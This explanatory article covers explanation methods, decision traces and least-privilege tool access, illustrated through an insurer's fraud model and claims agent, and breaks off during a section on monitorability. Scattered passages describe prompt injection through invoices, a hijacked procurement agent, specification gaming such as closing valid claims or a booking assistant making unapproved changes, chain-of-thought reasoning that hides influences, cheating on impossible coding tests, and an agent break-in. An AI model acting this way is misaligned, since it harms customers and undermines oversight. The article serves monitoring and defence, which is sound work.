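# Explainability, decision traceability and controlled tool access in deployed AI systems

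## What the three controls are and what they act on

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems use three kinds of control over them. They obtain explanations of why a system gave a particular output, keep records from which someone can later reconstruct a decision, and limit the tools and data a system can reach. Explanation methods come from machine-learning research, while record-keeping and access limits come mostly from computer security. Language models that act through other software have brought these controls together. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommended that such systems have interpretability tools that show the reasoning behind decisions, logging by default, and permissions limited to the minimum needed for approved tasks.

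### Explanation, trace and tool access

An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, made for a person or a checking program. It can be clear and still be wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI, including separate ones for clarity and correctness. Users should be able to understand the explanation, and it should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects that process.

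A trace is the time-ordered record of one run of a system, including inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and approvals. It shows only what happened. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome and from what evidence supports it. They point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. To find out what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it, an organisation needs provenance, meaning recorded links that show where each piece of information came from and what it influenced.

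Tool access control determines which tools a system can use, on which data, with whose authority, and when a person has to approve first. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the rule with an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Without write access to the logs, it could not have changed them, however the model interpreted the request.

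Explanations and traces change what happens only when a person or program reads them and acts, whereas an access limit blocks an action directly. For example, a payment system can reject a transfer above an agent's ceiling, whatever led to the request. Live monitoring combines traces with access limits. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the record shows unexpected behaviour.

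Access limits do not distinguish sensible uses of a permission from harmful ones. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. Every step falls within the agent's permissions. The audit log also looks legitimate because each entry is recorded under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

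### Origins

Explanation research took its present shape in the 2010s around opaque classifiers, models that sort cases into categories through calculations too large for a person to follow. Access control and audit logging are older and developed alongside computers that many people shared. Significant effort went into the security of Multics, an early multi-user system, and in 1974 Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from it, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded that article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its design principles include least privilege, and its glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations and thus as the unit of accountability. This definition ties permissions and records together, because a log can link an action to someone only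 if the permission belonged to someone. The glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that a requester must follow before gaining access and that allows for human judgement. Approval steps for AI agents serve the same purpose. Agent traces also borrow from software engineering. Wang and colleagues cite PROV-DM, a 2013 web standard for describing where data came from, and OpenTelemetry, a specification for following one request through many connected programs.

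NIST issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) partly to learn whether principles from the 1970s suit AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), reports wide agreement among respondents that the fundamentals of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) identifies least privilege combined with isolation and runtime governance as the most recommended set of controls, and describes logging as essential but immature. Security vendors such as Palo Alto and Splunk are among those recommending the combination, and agreement among filings does not measure how well the controls work.

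IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that older access systems typically fix permissions in advance and tie them to a single individual. These systems need adapting partly because an agent may act for several people with different permissions, or start further agents and pass its authority on to them.

### Two kinds of system

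A predictive model takes a set of facts about a case and returns a score or a category. A person or a fixed rule, not the model, then acts on the result.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and continues. There is no agreed definition, as IMDA acknowledges, but the official ones overlap. NIST describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that people oversee the system far less often than it acts. This condition matters most for the controls, because there would be much less need to reconstruct or restrict actions if a person checked each one before it took effect.

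The scaffolding, the code around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and stores its history and memory, is now usually called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The word is also used in an older sense from classic machine learning, where a harness is a suite for evaluating models, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes. The model itself only produces text. To affect anything else, it has to issue a tool call, a structured request for other software to run a function, such as a database query or a payment. Tool orchestration is deciding which tools are called, in what order and with whose authority.

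A motor insurer, for example, might run one system of each kind. Its predictive model scores every incoming claim for fraud, using facts such as the amount, the age of the policy and the claimant's earlier claims. Claims with high scores go to a human investigator, and the rest go to an agent, which reads the claim form and the repair invoices, queries the policy database and can issue payments.

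Few insurers have gone this far. EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 companies in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. Only 84 of the 957 reported uses involved agents, mainly in early development, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*. The companies expected wider use in claims and fraud detection within three to five years.

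Official advice differs on whether the insurer should let an agent pay claims. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying claims. IMDA accepts that agents may make payments but proposes that a person approve them, in some arrangements only above a set amount. Its framework separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act. Tool access determines the action-space, while autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and how closely people are involved. An insurer can therefore give an agent the payment tool and still require a person to approve each payment.

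### One pass through the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The same steps apply to the insurer's agent.

1. *The harness assembles the prompt.* It joins the standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request. Each definition gives a tool's name, a description and the parameters it takes. Access control first attaches here, because the insurer can leave the payment tool off the list for an agent that only answers questions about claims. The trace also starts here, with the exact prompt and the version of the model.
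2. *The model responds.* It produces either a final message or a tool call, for instance a request to pay €1,200 to a certain garage. Any chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, appears at this point, and it is the most obvious raw material for an explanation. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
3. *The harness runs the call.* Before doing so it can check the request against rules and allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person. This is the main attachment point for access control, and the last moment at which the insurer can prevent the payment rather than try to recover it. The trace should hold the request, the outcome of the check and the name of anyone who approved it.
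4. *The result returns to the model.* The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The trace records the output. Text from outside enters the prompt by this route, including whatever a claimant has written in an attached document.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. According to Bolin, one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

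Sources differ on how much the harness should check in these steps. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness dispatches tool calls, enforces the sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks) and logs every step, but does not second-guess the model's outputs. *What makes a harness a harness* recommends that ordinary code compare the agent's claims with the facts and run the sensitive parts itself. An insurer can reconcile the two by leaving the model's reasoning alone and checking its actions. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that the policy was in force on the day of the accident before any money moves, regardless of what the model concluded about the claim.

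Codex also shows that each control can cover less than an organisation might assume. Its harness adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox and the rules for asking permission, but this message only informs the model. The sandbox enforces the restrictions, and it applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the insurer's payment tool comes from such a server, the payment system should enforce the ceiling on payments.

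The reasoning is also only partly visible. Codex receives a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An organisation that builds on such a model can record the summary as an explanation but cannot check it against the original reasoning.

The prompt is also not a complete trace. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. The insurer therefore has to store the full history separately as the conversation proceeds.

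The controls are simpler for the fraud model, which takes one input and produces one score. The explanation explains that score, and the trace can be a single row recording the input, the model version, the score and what the investigator did with it. The model calls no tools, so access limits apply to what happens after the score is produced, for example a rule that no claim may be refused on the score alone.

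### Unintended consequences and their sources

An unintended consequence is a harmful effect that neither the operator nor the user asked for. Both of the insurer's systems can produce one. People can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, as Syed and colleagues observe, but an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

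The most familiar source is error, where the output is wrong even though nobody interfered with the system. The agent misreads an invoice for €1,200 and pays €12,000, or the fraud model gives an honest claim a high fraud score and the claimant waits months for a new car.

Outsiders can cause the same €12,000 payment by manipulating the model. For example, someone could add a sentence to the invoice that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Outsiders can also tamper with the data used to train the model or plant a hidden trigger in the model.

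The third source is the system's own choice of means. Suppose a manager tells the insurer's agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it closes every claim with a missing document as withdrawn. The agent has read everything correctly and no attacker is involved, but it has closed valid claims. This is usually called specification gaming, which means that the system's actions satisfied the stated goal but defeated its purpose, whether or not the system intended this. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident as an example of the risk. The fraud model cannot fail in this way because it returns a score and has no steps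 to choose between.

NIST similarly separates attacks and deliberately planted backdoors from the behaviour of uncompromised models. The boundary between error and choice of means is less firm. An ambiguous instruction can produce either, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discuss misread intentions and specification gaming under one heading. The distinction still matters in practice. Reading invoices more accurately would have prevented the first €12,000 payment but not the second, and neither that nor a filter for planted instructions would have stopped the agent from closing the claims.

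### Lifecycle stages

The controls need attention at six stages:

- design
- development
- testing
- deployment
- operation
- retirement

Published schemes divide the sequence into different numbers of stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use four, from design to operation. Syed and colleagues use six, from specification to monitoring, and state that their framework still lacks empirical validation. Neither scheme has a separate stage for retirement, although after an insurer switches off an agent, its credentials can still work and a customer may dispute one of the agent's payments years later.

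## Explaining the output of a predictive model

Suppose the motor insurer's fraud model scores a claim at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the investigator wants to know why. If the insurer built a model simple enough to read, the investigator can examine it directly. Otherwise, the insurer can apply a separate method to the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation.

### Models that are readable by design

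A readable model serves as its own explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Scoring systems are also readable. They add up a few whole-number points, such as one for a prior arrest and minus one for being 40 or older, and a table converts the total into a probability.

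These models look handmade, but an algorithm learned them from past cases with known outcomes. It searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

The size can be the number of rules, and λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible rule lists is enormous, although the algorithm behind the three-rule model took less than a minute on data from one Florida county. Explaining an output takes almost no work, since the reader follows the rules. Most of the work comes earlier, when people who know the subject construct meaningful inputs. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this.

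### Shapley values

Feature attribution is a popular way to explain a trained model. It gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for an output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which were designed in game theory to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an attribution method based on these values.

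SHAP needs the model, the case and some way to stand in for features that it treats as unknown. It compares the model's output with and without each feature, for every combination of the other features. The share of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S and i) − v(S))

Here S is a set of features that does not include i, s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every such set. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes an equivalent and simpler procedure that adds the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all orders.

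Suppose that two features matter for the claim that scored 0.80. The account is new and the claim is large.

| What is known | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 |
| New account only | 0.30 |
| Large claim only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the account comes first, it adds 0.10 and the claim then adds 0.50. If the claim comes first, each adds 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives the account a share of 0.20 and the claim a share of 0.40, which add up to the whole rise of 0.60.

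The two features add a total of 0.40 on their own, so the other 0.20 of the rise comes from their combination. The method splits that 0.20 equally between them, so an investigator who sees only the shares cannot tell that a large claim on a new account is more suspicious than the two facts taken separately.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with the following three properties. The starting score and the shares add up to the model's output. A missing feature gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its share does not fall.

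Shapley values give each feature one number, but calculating them exactly means covering every combination of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms that avoid the full calculation. Some sample the combinations, which works for any model but introduces random error. Others use the structure of a particular type of model, such as decision trees, and run much faster.

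### Baselines and correlated features

Most models cannot run with an input left blank. To get a score with "only the large claim" known, the insurer has to substitute a value for the account's age, and the value it chooses affects the shares. The example above compared the claim with a small claim on an old account. If the insurer instead compares it with a small claim on a new account, the starting score is 0.30. The account's share is now zero and the claim's share is 0.50, although neither the model nor the claim has changed. Each set of shares explains why the claim scored higher than the particular small claim it was compared with.

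Even the way a feature is coded can change the share assigned to it. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses a person's sex and a baseline with every feature set to zero. For the same man and an equivalent model, the share for sex is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1. Software therefore often averages over many past cases instead of using one baseline.

There are two common ways to average over unknown features, and they give different results when features are correlated. Marginal Shapley values fill in the unknown features from all past cases, while conditional Shapley values use only values that are plausible given the known features. For example, another fraud model might look only at the size of the claim, and in the past data large claims might always have come from new accounts and small claims from old ones. Suppose the average score is 0.20 and a large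 claim scores 0.60. The marginal method attributes the whole rise of 0.40 to claim size. Under the conditional method, knowing that the account is new already implies that the claim is large, so claim size and account age each get 0.20, even though the model never uses account age. Chen and colleagues cite a real mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it was correlated with features such as blood pressure.

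*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. The insurer would use marginal values to debug its fraud model. Conditional values would be better for checking whether the model relies on a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, through other features.

Both methods have problems. Marginal values require running the model on combinations of features that may never occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal ones can mislead when features are highly dependent. Conditional values depend on a distribution that is usually unknown. The software has to estimate it, since there may be few past cases that match the known features exactly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this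 estimate with general-purpose models for data in tables. Because the results depend on these choices, an insurer that stores SHAP values should also store the baseline and the method.

A share is not a causal effect, so the 0.20 for the new account does not mean that opening an account makes anyone more likely to commit fraud. Chen and colleagues explain that even the marginal method changes only the numbers that go into the model, not the things in the world that they represent.

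A share is also not advice on what to change, because changing an input can move the score by a different amount than its share. In the original example, replacing the large claim with a small one would lower the score by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, although the claim's share was 0.40.

### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the opaque one near a single case. It needs the case, the ability to run the opaque model many times, and a description of the case in parts that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then works as follows:

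1. Create thousands of variants of the case by removing parts at random.
2. Run the opaque model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a limited number of parts.

LIME outputs a short list of parts of the input, each with a positive or negative weight. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the opaque model f on variants of the input, π sets how much each variant counts, and Ω penalises complexity.

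With 5,000 variants of the input, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

LIME's explanation depends on which variants count as close to the original input. If the opaque model's output changes direction even among close variants, a linear model may not fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so the contributions it assigns to features may not add up to the model's output. They derived weights that make the same kind of regression produce Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, works with any model.

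### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. In Rudin's example, a bank refuses a loan that it would have granted if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses such explanations as a way to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

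Finding a counterfactual is a constrained minimisation:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t and x′ in A

The original case is x and the altered case is x′. The function d measures the distance between them, f is the model, t is the threshold for a different outcome, and A contains the changes that the designer allows. A program searches through altered cases and runs the model on each one, so the search time depends mainly on the number of features and how long each run takes. The program outputs one or more altered cases, which anyone with access to the model can easily check by running it on them.

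Several counterfactuals can be valid for the same person. Suppose the insurer investigates claims that score 0.60 or more. The example claim is for €9,000 on a two-month-old account. The model treats claims above €5,000 as large and accounts younger than 12 months as new. A claim of €5,000 would have scored 0.30, and the same claim on a 12-month-old account would have scored 0.50, so either change would have avoided an investigation. The designer's definition of d determines whether €4,000 is a smaller change than ten months.

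The claimant cannot make the account older, so the designer might exclude that change. This leaves only the suggestion to claim less, which is poor advice for someone whose car needs €9,000 of repairs. Rudin similarly objects that the smallest change can differ between people for reasons that are not in the database.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) describes example-based explanations as showing similar past cases for which the model gave the same or a similar result. An insurer using this method needs an archive of claims and a measure of similarity. A program compares the new claim with each stored one and returns, for example, the five closest, with their scores and what investigators found. This takes little computation, but the insurer has to keep the archive and protect the privacy of the people in it. The examples can show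 how often the model was right about similar claims, but not which of the common features produced the score. The measure of similarity may also give weight to features that the model does not use.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists minded when the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the output, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

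The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, meaning how quickly the output changes with each input. They tested models trained on two tables of data about people, a set of news articles and a set of images. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk scores from only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for text, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words were the same and in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, was almost zero.

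Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about resolving disagreements between explanations at work described personal rules of thumb or no method. This figure comes from only 14 people, two of whom said they measured which explanation matched the model better.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is expected because they measure different things. A gradient shows the effect of a very small change, while a Shapley value compares the case with a baseline that may be far from it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. This gives users more consistent explanations, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

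### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Someone who sees a large positive share for the size of a claim may conclude that a slightly larger claim would have scored higher. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, so the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline.
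- It is linear, so if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's share is what it would be if the feature were considered alone.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces that can take any form near the case. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.
- The baseline includes values outside the range around the case that the user is asking about.

SHAP is complete and linear. So is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

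A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that the score depends only on the size of the claim, averages 0.20 on the baseline and is 0.60 for a claim of €9,000. Completeness requires the feature's share to be the difference between the two, 0.40. The share is the same whether the score is still rising at €9,000 or peaked at €8,000 and is falling. For richer models, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the case is compatible with any share.

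The result concerns a test that uses only the shares to decide, for example, whether the score is rising or falling. Sensitivity is the test's lowest chance of recognising a falling score across all models where the score is falling, and specificity is the equivalent for a rising score. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

This is a worst-case result, and a model trained on real data might be better behaved, so the researchers also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did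 well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features in one group are correlated. Attributions to groups of features can avoid this problem.

Both results limit what a reader can infer from Shapley values, but neither makes them wrong as a way to divide up a score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. This assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change. To find the score of a slightly smaller claim, an investigator needs only one run.

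### The debate over readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should not use opaque models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives if a readable model performs as well. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

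An approximation of a predictive model can match its predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica used a linear model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that race is correlated with both, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS does not.

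Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful features, the difference is often insignificant. The three-rule model described earlier predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. COMPAS is also so long that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the completed forms contain a mistake. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

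Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly accept that these explanations are approximations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that human experts' explanations often do not match how the experts reached their judgements either, and people still rely on them. An approximation can help a doctor predict how a system's output would change with different inputs. The paper cites studies in which approximations helped people's decisions and others in which they harmed them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for science, where simplified models are normal, but its defence applies only if researchers acknowledge the approximation and test what they infer from it.

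These replies show that an imperfect explanation can be useful, but not that the opaque model was necessary, which is Rudin's main question. They are also weaker when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to contest effectively in these cases. An insurer defending a refusal could choose the baseline or counterfactual that suits it best, whereas it has no incentive to do so when looking for faults in its own model.

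If a fraud model uses a dozen named facts, the insurer can settle much of this by training a readable model and comparing the two. Readability is much harder to define for photographs of damaged cars, although Rudin thinks some forms of it are possible there without losing accuracy.

### Finding faults in a model

Engineers are often the only people who see these explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often used them only internally, for troubleshooting.

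Explanations can reveal leaked labels, which are information in the training data that gives away the answer but will not be available in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Similarly, an insurer's data might contain a case number that only suspected frauds receive. A model that relied on this number would seem excellent in testing but fail on new claims. Explanations of its predictions would expose the problem by listing the case number as the top factor.

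Explanations can also expose spurious cues, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on test data from the same source, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. On a new set of web pages, it was only 57% accurate. A version trained without many of these cues was 89% accurate on the original test and 69% accurate on the new pages. People without machine-learning expertise could usually identify the better model from the explanations.

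In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model.

That study was small, and the fault was obvious once LIME highlighted it. Subtler faults are harder to find. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal spurious cues, and another study in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models. The near-random results that Bilodeau and colleagues reported also included a test for spurious features. Attributions are therefore better for suggesting which features might be spurious than for ruling them out. An engineer who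 suspects that a model relies on the case number can change it on a sample of claims and see whether the scores change, or retrain the model without it.

Data can change after training, which is called drift, so the insurer needs to repeat its checks. It could compare the average share of each feature from month to month. If the share for new accounts doubles, the cause might be a new type of fraud, an advertising campaign that brought in many honest customers, or a fault in the customer database. The insurer cannot tell which from the shares alone, so it also has to compare the scores with what its investigators later find.

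## Explaining what a language model agent did

Suppose the insurer's claims agent pays €12,000 on an invoice for €1,200, and a manager asks why. Feature attribution works best for a model with a fixed list of inputs and one output, like the fraud model. It is less suited to the agent, which reads long documents, takes many steps and writes text that it later rereads.

A language model agent's input can run to many thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). An attribution method would have to sample from a vast number of combinations of them and run a large model again for every sample. An insurer could treat each document as one feature, but a manager would then learn only that the invoice got most of the credit, not that the agent misread a decimal point. Deleting single words produces broken text, on which the model may behave differently than on real invoices.

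The output is a tool call made of many tokens. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different payment on a second run. An attribution method needs a single number to divide among the inputs. The insurer could use the probability that the model gave to "12,000", but choosing a different number would change the shares.

The biggest difficulty in explaining an agent's actions is that its outputs become later inputs. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice at step 3, writes a note with the wrong total at step 5 and pays that total at step 40. Attribution at step 40 would trace the payment to the note but miss the misreading. Removing the invoice and running the agent again would not isolate the invoice's effect either, because the agent might ask the claimant for another copy and reach step 40 with a different history.

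To explain an agent's behaviour, people read its chain of thought, ask the model afterwards for an account of what it did, or analyse its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### The chain of thought and the hint test

The chain of thought is the easiest of these to use. If the agent wrote "the invoice total is 12,000" before paying, the manager has found the mistake. The text can also show options the agent considered and rejected, which don't appear in its tool calls. The written reasoning is part of the calculation, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. But much of the calculation happens in the activations and never becomes text.

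Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they let customers read. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, and Google shows the full text in its console but not through its API. Sources differ on Anthropic. *Beyond Training* lists a setting that returns the raw reasoning, but *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Claude 4 models returned only summaries.

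Researchers often check the faithfulness of a chain of thought with a hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another answer, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor chose D.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint as a reason.

If a hint changed the model's answer and the model's reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Mentioning the hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. The model might write that it used the hint only to confirm its own result when it had copied the answer.

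The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are long out of date, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but newer models' reasoning still leaves out some of what influenced their answers. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a patient's self-diagnosis shifted the model's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument.

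*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares the hint to a leaked answer, a belief the user stated or a prompt injection, all of which agents meet in ordinary work. The insurer's agent could pay a claim because of a sentence planted in the invoice, yet cite only the policy terms in its reasoning.

### Faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring

Reasoning text can leave out some causes and still reveal misconduct. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. They argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement for safety monitoring, and difficult or impossible to measure. They instead measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor,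 usually another language model, can predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour.

Monitorability depends on the monitor and the property being monitored, as well as on the text. A monitor that can't process French can't use faithful reasoning written in French, and one that reliably detects unauthorised payments may miss that the agent treats older claimants differently. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the steps leading to it. That fits the hint results, because an agent can copy an answer without writing out any steps but would probably need to write them out to carry out a complicated fraud.

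Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found cases where internal analysis and monitoring led to different conclusions. In a study of reasoning about security vulnerabilities, they found relevant information in the models' activations and evidence that it influenced the output, but a monitor that also had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. In another study, using hints from an authority, a monitor could tell changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

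The insurer may need both properties. It needs reasoning that a monitor can check for signs of a wrongful payment before the money goes out. It also has to tell claimants why the agent refused a claim, which requires the actual reasons, and an omitted cause matters there even if the agent did nothing wrong.

Reasoning transcripts helped in investigating a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside inquiry, said it would have been much harder without the transcripts, according to Infobae's report on GPT-6 Astra (2026).

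### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* introduced the most extensive set of tests so far. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. One gives the model a medical case with and without the patient's own diagnosis.
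- **Process evaluations** use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. Experts list the solutions. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of them in its output.
- **Outcome-property evaluations** use tasks where the result shows whether the model did something in particular. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes every test, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to detect this.

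The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

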